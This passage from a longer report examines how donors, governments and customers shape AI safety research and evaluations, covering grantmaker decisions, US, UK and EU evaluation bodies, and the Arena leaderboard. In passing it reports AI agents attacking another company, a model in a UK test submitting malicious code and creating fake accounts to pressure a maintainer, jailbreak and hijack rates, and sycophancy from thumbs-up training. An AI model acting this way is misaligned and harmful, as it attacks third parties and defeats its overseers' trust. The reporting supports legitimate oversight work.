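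Good Ventures said that it had made the decision itself, not Open Philanthropy's staff, and that the decision did not reflect the value of the recipients' work. Its leaders had too little time to engage with so many subjects and wanted to concentrate on strategies where they felt "more bought in". This is an unusually candid account of how a donor's preferences can override expert advice. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* notes that Good Ventures has no staff of its own, so Tuna and Moskovitz rely on Coefficient to find and assess grants. The couple can still reject grants that Coefficient recommends.

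A donor's refusal to fund a topic does less damage when other donors are willing to fund it. Rethink Priorities, a research group that lost funding in 2024, found another donor for its work on insects but had no secure funding for other projects on invertebrates and wild animals. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, now funds work on the welfare of AI systems, and by October 2025 Good Ventures was willing to consider funding work on digital minds again. By then, people who wanted to study the subject had lost about a year of potential support from the field's largest donor, at a time when AI was changing quickly.

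Berger said in 2024 that such heavy reliance on one funder was a structural risk. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) states that the organisation wants to keep betting on neglected and "sometimes weird" topics. It can do so only while its donors agree, or if it finds enough other donors.

### Fear of losing the next grant

Donors can also influence people they never refuse. In September 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended a grant to John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher. Manifund reports that the fund withdrew the recommendation on 3 October because of public statements it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". Wentworth had already received a smaller payment, but the donors would not pay the rest.

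The fund objected to the statements rather than the research, and few people would want to bar a donor from withdrawing in such a case. Other researchers may still conclude that they can lose a grant over a public remark, even after the grant has been announced. The fund has also said that it does not want to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame and coarsen public debate about AI. That is a reasonable aim, but someone with a harsh, accurate criticism of an AI company has to guess whether the fund would consider it that kind of work.

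How much money a recipient risks by offending a donor depends on what other funding it could get. Suppose a group with a $5 million budget is about to publish a paper disputing a donor's central belief, and the paper lowers the chance that an offended donor will renew its grant by 5 percentage points. If that donor supplies $4 million, the expected loss is $200,000. If ten donors supply $500,000 each and only one is offended, the expected loss is $25,000. But having many donors protects the group only if they disagree with one another, because if all ten hold the belief and react in the same way, the expected loss is $250,000.

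FAR.AI says that its varied funding helps it stay independent. Its main supporters in 2025 were Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the AI industry's safety fund, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank that Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, helped to start. Having these five funders is safer than depending on Coefficient alone, but they are less varied than they appear.

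There is little direct evidence that recipients hold back. In an online debate about the 2024 decision, the head of an organisation that Open Philanthropy had funded told Moskovitz that people there had become more cautious. Moskovitz accepted that there had been a chilling effect but said it was unintended. This is a single exchange, and neither of them identified a paper that someone had softened or abandoned.

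### Donors' money in AI companies

Several of the largest donors have had close financial ties to the companies whose risks their recipients study. In 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded OpenAI, then a nonprofit, a grant of $30 million over three years, and Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The grant gave Open Philanthropy influence at OpenAI but no shares.

In 2021 Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million. Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now called Macroscopic) also invested. Schmidt and his wife fund Schmidt Sciences. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large part of OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation and the grantmakers that these investors fund or run account for $1,434 million, or 77 percent, of the money expected in 2026. The total includes these grantmakers even if the investor has since sold the shares.

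Donors' current holdings are mostly private. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI. Bass (2026), a critic of AI safety groups, alleged on social media that Good Ventures holds more than $7 billion of Anthropic stock that Moskovitz gave it, and that METR is therefore on Anthropic's payroll. The figure is unconfirmed, but if it is right, a report that lowered Anthropic's value by 1 percent would cost Good Ventures over $70 million, more than most of the organisations it supports spend in a year.

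Anthropic does not set METR's budget, and METR has publicly disputed Anthropic's account of its own risks, so the conclusion about METR does not follow. Bass also argues that the shares give donors a reason to spread alarm, because fear makes Anthropic's products seem powerful and invites regulation that suits the company. But Open Philanthropy was already paying for work on AI risk in 2017, four years before Moskovitz could have bought any Anthropic shares. A better worry is that donors who own shares may prefer research on how to make powerful AI safe, which assumes that somebody will build it, to research on whether to stop building it, which threatens the value of their shares. But Tallinn also supports speed limits on AI development and off-switches, either of which could make AI shares less valuable.

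The OpenAI Foundation has the closest ties to an AI company, because most of its wealth is its stake in OpenAI. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the foundation's work on what it calls AI resilience, which covers biological and cyber threats, the safety of AI models, and AI's effect on young people. The foundation doesn't take applications for work on model safety, and its staff choose the recipients. A study that found OpenAI's models unsafe could reduce the value of the foundation's assets. The foundation might still pay for such a study, but outsiders won't be able to tell until it publishes its grants.

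Anthropic's money could soon become just as important. All seven co-founders have said they will give away 80 percent of their shares, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits a further 5 percent of the company's shares, subject to stockholder approval, to a fund that the company owns outright. The board may add 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in Anthropic's value above a set baseline. If the value rose by half and the board added the full amount, the fund's stake would grow from 5 to 7 percent of the company and be worth 2.1 times as much. The fund might pay for large donations to nonprofits or for help to workers who lose their jobs. Work on jobs would fill a gap left by donors who concentrate on catastrophes, but the better Anthropic does, the more the fund will have to give.

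Future donations could far exceed any figure in Manifund's table. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the Anthropic and OpenAI stock market listings to create the world's largest charitable organisations. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the listings will produce $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If donors spent a tenth of that each year, 5 percent of their annual spending would equal the 2026 total for AI safety.

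TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that the budget for examining AI companies would then shrink whenever those companies' shares fell. If AI shares fell by 80 percent, the size of crash that Chen asks funders to consider, a donor with 70 percent of a fortune in them would lose 56 percent of that fortune. TNW argues that the need for scrutiny would grow at the same time. That is true if an accident causes the crash, but if the crash happens because AI has stopped improving, there may be less to scrutinise. Either way, groups that had hired staff in the boom would have to cut projects, however important the research was.

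### Rules that separate donors from AI profits

Some of the best AI safety work happens in for-profit companies, and Coefficient has begun to invest in them. In October 2026 it announced that by default neither it nor Good Ventures would keep the shares it receives from investments in AI and biosecurity companies. Coefficient will immediately donate them to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys bed nets. The purpose, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), is to keep Coefficient's work on AI policy "credibly independent". Coefficient expects the investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027.

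The rule removes a conflict of interest, because without it Coefficient could fund research that favoured a certain regulation and then profit from shares in a company that helps others comply. But the rule applies only to Coefficient's own investments, not to shares that Moskovitz or other donors may already own.

Donating the shares may also benefit Coefficient indirectly. It had given the Against Malaria Foundation $212 million in August (Coefficient Giving, 2026), and Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced another $2 billion for malaria grants. If the charity one day sells donated AI shares for $100 million, Coefficient could give it $100 million less and spend the difference elsewhere, leaving Coefficient as well off as if it had kept the shares. Nothing suggests that Coefficient plans to do this, and the charity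 says it could use $4–5 billion of new money over six years, so the shares need not replace grants. Coefficient could rule this out by promising not to count the shares when it decides how much to give.

The Astralis Foundation, which supports AI safety work in Europe and Asia, restricts the source of its money instead. It takes no money from major AI companies, their employees, governments, or political parties active in AI policy. It pools gifts from more than a dozen donors and says none of them dominates. As with METR's donation rule, the ban on employees' gifts does not obviously cover investors. Astralis does not accept unsolicited proposals, so it may be more independent of AI companies than other donors but no more open to unfamiliar questions.

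Both rules deal with money. Neither would have changed what Good Ventures did in 2024, which had nothing to do with AI shares.

### Questions that nobody else would buy

Donors can fairly answer much of this criticism by saying that many of the questions would have gone unstudied without them. Berger's example is Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that might work against their developers. Coefficient gave Redwood a grant of $36.6 million in November 2025, and Berger told Smith that such an organisation "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood and METR to investigate, and Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

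This research had no customers when it began. Few companies expected their AI agents to break into other people's computers, and few voters had heard of the problem. Berger argues that philanthropy suits causes that have a strong ethical case but lack majority support and a market, and that governments are slower to act and have struggled to keep expert staff. The investigation supports this argument, because OpenAI would have had fewer qualified outsiders to call if donors had waited until most people took the danger seriously.

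The argument is less helpful to a researcher whose unpopular question does not appeal to donors either. It also cannot show that the donors chose the best questions, because people remember the early bets that succeeded. Judging the choices fairly would require comparing the projects the donors funded with those they turned down.

General support addresses another part of the criticism. A recipient can drop a planned study when something more urgent comes up, or publish a result that surprises the donor, without negotiating. In 2025, Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact a three-year general support grant of $25.6 million, and three years is long enough to finish most projects before the donor decides whether to renew. The donor still chooses the recipient, and will probably choose one that already wants to study what the donor considers important.

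### Influence or agreement?

Someone who believes that AI could cause a catastrophe will choose to study catastrophes and will also appeal to donors who believe the same. So the fact that most of a donor's grantees share its views does not show that the donor changed anyone's mind. In a hypothetical field of 100 researchers, 30 think catastrophe is the most important AI risk. If a donor funds 25 of those 30 and 5 of the others, 83 percent of the funded researchers will hold a view that only 30 percent of the field holds, even though everyone has said what they believe.

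As with food companies and research on exercise, the published work is lopsided whether donors change what recipients say or only choose people who agree with them. The remedy depends on which is happening. Longer grants and general support would help in the first case but do little in the second, where the field needs donors with other beliefs.

A sudden change in funding would help distinguish donors' influence over what researchers study from influence over what they conclude. S&P's switch to charging issuers similarly helped show how the source of payment affected bond ratings. Good Ventures stopped funding some topics in 2024 and became open to funding work on digital minds again in 2025. If researchers who had worked on a dropped topic kept publishing on it with other funding, then stopped when that ran out, this would show that funding determined what they could study, but not what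 they concluded. A change in their stated views after a new donor arrived, with no new findings to explain it, would be evidence that funding influenced their conclusions.

Researchers could also compare grant recipients with applicants who narrowly missed out. In 2026 grantmaking.ai, a Manifund project, received 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91, and 33 projects shared $1 million. If all 33 were among those endorsed, 58 endorsed projects did not get a grant. Researchers could record what both groups believed about AI risk beforehand and ask them again two years later. If recipients' views moved towards the donor's and the others' did not, initial agreement with the donor could not explain the change. But the groups are small. If about half of each changed their views, the margin of error on the difference would be about 21 percentage points either way, so the study could detect only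 a very large effect. Coefficient gives away a thousand times as much and could run a much bigger study, ideally by choosing at random among applications it rated equally good.

Rejected proposals would be the most useful evidence of how donors affect which questions get studied, but grantmakers seldom publish them. Manifund's Trace database covers more than 4,900 grants, but researchers can't learn from a list of grants which subjects donors turned down. Grantmakers could publish the topic of each rejected proposal and the main reason for rejecting it, without names. Researchers could then see whether donors had repeatedly rejected a neglected subject or nobody had proposed it.

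## What do governments do to the evaluations they fund?

Governments can pay for evaluations out of taxes, so evaluators can study questions that don't appeal to donors or AI companies. Unlike other funders, governments can also order a company to hand over a model and make it a crime to reveal what the tests found. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union all pay for AI evaluations but have given their evaluators very different budgets and powers.

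### Three evaluation bodies

The American body, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and promised, according to MeriTalk, that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". In September 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", as the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* explains. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

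The American centre, CAISI, is small. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives about $15 million for 2026, which includes half of a two-year loan, and says the British institute has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80–90 million. Coefficient Giving's grant to Epoch AI in October 2026 was more than twice CAISI's basic annual budget.

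Britain's AI Security Institute was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The government announced the new name in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, where it said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, not on bias or freedom of speech.

The European Union's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose AI models and buys some of the expertise it needs. In 2025 it invited bids for six technical assistance contracts worth about €9 million in total. Five cover particular kinds of risk, and the sixth covers software for testing agents. METR's work for the office on loss of control is one example of this paid help.

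| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | CAISSI | AI Security Institute | AI Office |
| Money | $10 million a year, plus a temporary loan | Roughly $80–90 million a year | About €9 million for outside technical help, besides the office's own costs |
| Can it demand access to a model? | No | No | Yes, since August 2026 |
| Main risks | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, weaknesses in Chinese models | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, crime, loss of control | Cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control, manipulation, wider effects on society |
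| What does the public see? | Since June 2026, mainly general guidance and results for Chinese models | Its own research and some test results, with others appearing in companies' documents | Whatever the Commission decides to release, since the law does not make it publish its evaluations |

The American centre tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and in May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026) reports that NIST had renegotiated earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's directives and the White House's AI Action Plan. The administration did not disclose the details, so the public cannot check what changed. Transformer reports that the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, the part of its website that described the three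 new agreements.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

The centre's best-known publication is its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models anyone can download. The White House had chosen the subject in its Action Plan, where it told the centre to study the most capable Chinese models and publish the results.

The centre compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic) on 19 public and private benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20 percent more software and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those running on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. When testers used a common jailbreak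 (a way of phrasing a request to get round a model's safeguards), the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

Lutnick said in the announcement that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The centre's staff, quoted by MeriTalk, warned that including a model in the report did not "assert their superiority over any other model" and that the measurements had known limitations. Someone who read only the announcement would have come away with a stronger conclusion than the testers were willing to draw.

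The announcement also stated that DeepSeek's models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models". The evidence was that one American model cost 35 percent less, on average, than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance. Even if that comparison is sound, it is weak evidence for a general claim about American models.

Another finding depended on the choice of questions. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. This is useful, but a test built from Beijing's talking points can't detect an American slant.

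Hartford, a critic of the evaluation, argues that NIST blurred the difference between using DeepSeek's own online service and running a downloaded model elsewhere, where DeepSeek never sees the user's data. Hartford adds that the tests found no malicious behaviour, only models that were easier to jailbreak and somewhat worse on certain benchmarks. The point about downloads is good. The point about malice matters less, because a business whose AI agent emails its passwords to a criminal is harmed whether or not the developer intended it.

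The centre evaluated DeepSeek again in the spring of 2026, under the same president and commerce secretary, but the result reads quite differently. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) contains no boast from Lutnick and reports that the new model was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. The centre had also committed to a set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made American models look best.

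DeepSeek's own figures had suggested that V4 Pro was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, then about two months old. The centre placed it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. To combine results from different tests, it gave each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumed that the probability of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

It then converted ability into points, with every additional 200 points roughly tripling the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent. If DeepSeek's comparison were right, the figure for Opus 4.6 would be close to 50 percent.

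Much of that difference came from the choice of tests. V4 Pro did well on the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported and worse on others, including a programming test that the centre had built and kept private. A customer choosing a model would want to know this, and DeepSeek had little reason to point it out. So the centre did good work despite political control of its agenda, and its second report even contradicted the first one's headline about cost.

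### The pull towards national security

Governments pay most readily for evidence about threats to the state. NIST has said the American centre's pre-release tests will focus on demonstrable risks from cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. An executive order of 2 June 2026 added a testing process for cyber abilities, run by the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA. Its aims include protecting American technological advantages from foreign adversaries, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

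Britain has moved in the same direction. The government dropped bias from the institute's priorities and, in 2025, appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, its communications intelligence agency, as the institute's interim director.

Governments have good reasons to be involved in some evaluations. Testing whether a model gives useful advice on making a nerve agent requires knowing how to make one, and most people who know that work for governments or under their supervision. Intelligence agencies also know which computer systems attackers are trying to break into. A university would struggle to do this work and might create new dangers by trying.

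The AI companies' shared fund and the largest donor have chosen much the same subjects as governments, so government money does little to fill the gaps they leave. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) argues for publicly and philanthropically funded research institutes that would also examine data privacy and the reliability of information, neither of which gets much attention from a body concerned with national security.

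The European Union has kept a broader list of risks. The AI Office's invitation to bidders included harmful manipulation and wider effects on society as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A researcher studying whether chatbots manipulate lonely people has a better chance of getting government money from the EU than from the US, though about €9 million is split among six contracts, which does not leave much for any one subject.

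Governments can lose interest in a question even when it concerns national security. In November 2025 NIST reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26 percent of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English. Under the Action Plan, the centre was supposed to publish such evaluations where appropriate, but it had reportedly stopped by the summer of 2026. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, asked Lutnick whether it would test future Chinese models for propaganda at all (Khanna 2026).

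### Secrecy

The Wall Street Journal first reported, citing unnamed sources, that White House officials told the centre in June 2026 to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while the administration put the new executive order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report. Under the order, companies can choose to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before a wider release. The tests of cyber abilities are classified, and the director of the National Security Agency decides when to share the results with developers and researchers.

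NIST's news page lists several items from the centre since June, including draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks, so the AP's November report that the centre had "stopped publishing its research" is too sweeping. The page also lists assessments of three Chinese models, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, but none devoted to an American one. In 2024 the American and British institutes published joint pre-release tests of American models.

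Publishing only the results for Chinese models can make them look worse than American ones when they are not. Suppose 40 percent of models from each country have a serious flaw. If an agency tests ten from each and publishes only the Chinese results, the public will hear about four flawed Chinese models and no flawed American ones.

The explanation may be partly practical. The three Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so an evaluator doesn't need permission to test them or publish the scores. The British institute, AISI, has also published cyber results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it picked as leading open-weight models. But American companies release open-weight models too, and the centre included one of OpenAI's in its first DeepSeek study.

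The Kimi K3 assessment, which the two institutes carried out together in July, is an example of what the public still gets. Testers ran the model on a simulated company network where a full takeover took 32 steps. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached 28.5. On a separate test involving 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, while the strongest American models did so in 20 cases on average.

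By these measures, the American models were much more dangerous when used by an attacker. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities, and noted that the public versions keep them on. They found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, but did not report whether the American models' safeguards would. That result would have been more useful to most Americans, whose employers are more likely to use an American model.

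Some secrecy is necessary, both to avoid helping attackers and to stop developers from training their models to pass the test. But the Kimi K3 assessment reports scores without explaining how to carry out an attack, and NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) summarizes mixed results in a few paragraphs. GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did, but seemed harder to hijack than other open-weight Chinese models. The government could describe American models in the same detail without helping attackers much.

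Hiding the rules is harder to justify. The administration has a voluntary framework for testing models before release, and Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act to see it. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the suit first produced 132 pages with nearly everything of interest blacked out. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

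If the government doesn't publish its criteria for delaying a model, outsiders cannot tell whether it treats companies alike. Suppose it asks one company to delay a model for a month and lets a competitor release its own. The public couldn't tell whether the first model was more dangerous or the second company had better connections in Washington. The details of a test may need to stay secret, but publishing a criterion such as "a model that completes this kind of attack in more than half of attempts needs extra safeguards" would reveal little to an attacker.

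### Dependence on the government of the day

The American centre has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

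In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials at the centre would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science and technology office, and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. Cairncross was also one of the officials who told the centre to stop publishing, and his office refused Protect Democracy's request.

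In November the AP gave a slightly different account, in which two unnamed former officials said that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. An informal arrangement is harder to oversee than an official transfer, because Congress cannot easily question an undocumented chain of command.

Critics told the AP they feared the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. The two former officials described a reporting line but did not describe any changed result. But the condition for softening a report, r × V > e × C, applies to civil servants as well as contractors. For civil servants, V is the value of keeping their jobs or keeping the centre open. Classification lowers e, the chance that anyone outside will find out.

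Others argue that moving closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and more money. It has lacked both. When the administration blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in the summer, the centre seems to have tested the technology only days earlier, and Transformer concludes that its results had little effect on what happened. The real contest was between people who had the president's ear, among them the treasury secretary and the chief of staff. A technical adviser in the next room might have been harder to ignore. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which also funds outside evaluators.)

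The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that cuts to agencies, contradictory policies and openness to outside interests have undermined trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI. If so, people will also have less trust in the government testing centre's honest findings. Someone who has heard that the White House fires directors for having worked at Anthropic may doubt an unfavourable report on Anthropic, even if the testing was careful.

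Britain's institute is more stable, but politics still affects it. A Conservative government created it, and a Labour government changed its name and priorities. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. This helps the institute's findings reach decision-makers, but it means the same person assesses AI risks and advises a government that wants AI to produce economic growth. The government announced the new name together with an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services, so it was seeking help from a company whose models the institute tests.

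Writing an evaluator's duties into law would give it some protection. A bill before the US Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would do this for the American centre and authorise up to $20 million a year for it. Congress would still decide each year how much of that money to provide, and the president would still have considerable influence over who ran the centre.

### Companies' money and contractors' clients

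Britain's institute also runs the Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million for research on keeping AI systems under control and acting as people intend. AI companies contribute to it, and OpenAI has pledged £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Because the institute organises the fund, no single company can give the money only to researchers it likes.

Britain's institute tests OpenAI's models, however, and Apollo Research refuses separate grants from any organisation it evaluates. The conflict of interest is weaker at the institute than it would be at Apollo because the money goes to outside researchers rather than the institute's own testers. But a harsh evaluation could still put off a contributor, which matters to an institute that is proud of a large fund. The institute could reduce this risk by asking for several years' money in advance.

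The subject also suits the contributors, who want to sell models that customers can control. A study of whether AI companies are becoming too powerful would need other funding. In the United States, that might be a federal research grant from a programme such as AI Forge, although grant programmes also list the topics they prefer to fund.

The European Commission has a related problem with its contractors, because few groups can test the most capable models and many of them also work for the companies that build those models. Suppose a firm wins €1 million to design a test for the AI Office and earns €5 million a year from AI companies that will have to take it. If a demanding test raises the chance of losing that business by 5 percentage points, the firm's expected loss is €250,000 a year, a quarter of its fee for the test.

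EU procurement rules let the Commission reject a bidder if it establishes that the bidder has conflicting interests that could harm the work. The rule's effect depends on which interests count as conflicting. If only current contracts count, a firm can finish a job for an AI company in May and bid in June. If free model access counts as well, the rule could exclude even METR. A sensible compromise would be to accept bidders with such interests but keep them out of decisions about their own clients, and to publish the interests they declare.

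### What a government can do that other payers cannot

Governments do not have a model to sell. They may want their own country's companies to win, but a low score for GPT-5.5 hurts the commerce secretary far less than it hurts OpenAI. The second DeepSeek evaluation shows the benefit, since the centre caught a developer choosing flattering benchmarks and also published a result that favoured the Chinese product. Joint work is a further safeguard, because American officials would have needed the British institute's cooperation to slant the Kimi K3 assessment.

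Britain's institute has also published an account of an incident in one of its own tests. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute was running the model with internet access and without its cyber safeguards. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, published in October, reported that no harm had resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, even though the model, when asked separately, often said that such an attack would be harmful.

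This is valuable evidence that a model's stated views can reveal little about its behaviour, and a company might well have kept it private. The institute is well placed to explain what the model did, but because it was investigating its own test, an outsider should judge whether the institute should have left the internet connected.

Voters and their representatives can also demand answers from a government in ways that they cannot from a foundation. For example, nobody can use the Freedom of Information Act to ask the OpenAI Foundation for a list of its grants. In June, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) made a Republican's case for openness, arguing that published evaluations help American researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. In his August letter, Khanna asked for the specific reasons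 officials had blocked the centre's reports.

So far these efforts have produced more questions than documents. They have mainly affected e, because officials who want to suppress a finding now know that senators, a congressman and a group of lawyers are looking for it.

Legal power over access could make a larger difference. In September Anthropic declined to give Britain's institute its latest model, and the institute could do nothing about it. American and British evaluators therefore have the same reason as METR to stay on good terms with the companies. Transformer notes that the companies' own documents on several leading models list weaknesses the British institute found, so cooperation can work well when a company is willing.

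Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can fine a company that refuses up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. An evaluator backed by these powers does not need the company to invite it back, so V, the value of keeping a company's goodwill, falls close to zero as far as access is concerned.

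The law still leaves some reasons for caution. The Commission has to protect trade secrets, so companies have grounds to dispute what it may release, and the AI Office is also supposed to encourage the use of AI in Europe. The AI Office can do little with its right to inspect unless it has people who know what to look for, and it has to compete for them with the companies it inspects.

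## What do customers, audiences and advertisers reward?

Customers pay for answers that help them make or save money, and many of them want to know which AI model performs best. The company Arena publishes the best-known rankings, which are based on public votes and free to read. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and later called itself LMArena. According to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite the rankings when they launch new models.

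### How Arena turns votes into scores

A visitor to Arena types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, says in *$100M in eight months* that visitors have cast more than 82 million votes.

Counting wins alone would flatter a model that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for estimating skill from contests between pairs. It gives each AI model a score R, and the chance that model A beats model B is

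p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400)).

Arena's software calculates the scores that best fit people's votes. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64 percent of their contests, and one that leads by 10 points should win about 51 percent. Arena can compare two models that have never been matched against each other, as long as a chain of contests with other models connects them.

The scores measure what voters like. Someone who asks a medical question can tell which answer is clearer, but often not which is correct. Voters also have biases unrelated to quality. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that when Arena began inserting contests into ordinary chats, voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena adjusted its formula for both biases.

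Pleasing users can conflict with safety. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the updated model flattered people too much. OpenAI later said that training on users' thumbs-up ratings had probably contributed to the flattery.

### Who pays Arena?

Arena started selling evaluations in September 2025. Its customers get a detailed analysis of how models perform with Arena's users, samples of the feedback, and agreed delivery dates. Its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) had passed $30 million by December and $100 million by June 2026. The Next Web points out that customers pay for what they use instead of subscribing, so this income could fall quickly.

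Roof and Drew name OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft as Arena's customers in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*. Arena therefore earns money from companies whose products it ranks in public. Investors have gained so far, as Arena's valuation rose from $1.7 billion in January 2026 to $3.1 billion in October, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

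Companies do not pay for their place in the ranking, so Arena is more like an auditor that also sells consulting than a bond-rating agency. When it launched the paid service, LMArena promised to evaluate all public models by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest". Arena has less freedom to favour a client than an auditor does, because the public votes and outsiders can inspect the ranking software and some of the data. But Arena decides how often each model appears, when to retire it, and what a company may test in private.

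### The dispute over private testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined those decisions using records of about 2 million contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, an AI company that enters its own models, and they began the study after noticing that one of those models seemed to appear less often than its competitors.

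The researchers collected extra contests from the site between January and March 2025 to look for unreleased models under false names. They traced 27 to Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 to Google, but found none from university laboratories. Meta had another 16 on Arena's ranking for models that work with images. A company could test many versions this way, see their scores, and publish only its favourite.

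How much this helped is disputed. Singh and colleagues did not have the scores of Meta's hidden versions, so they simulated the process. Their paper gives inconsistent results, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena objected that the size of the gain depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. It estimated that a company that tested 50 versions would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain would vanish as new votes came in. An 11-point lead means winning 51.6 percent of contests instead of half.

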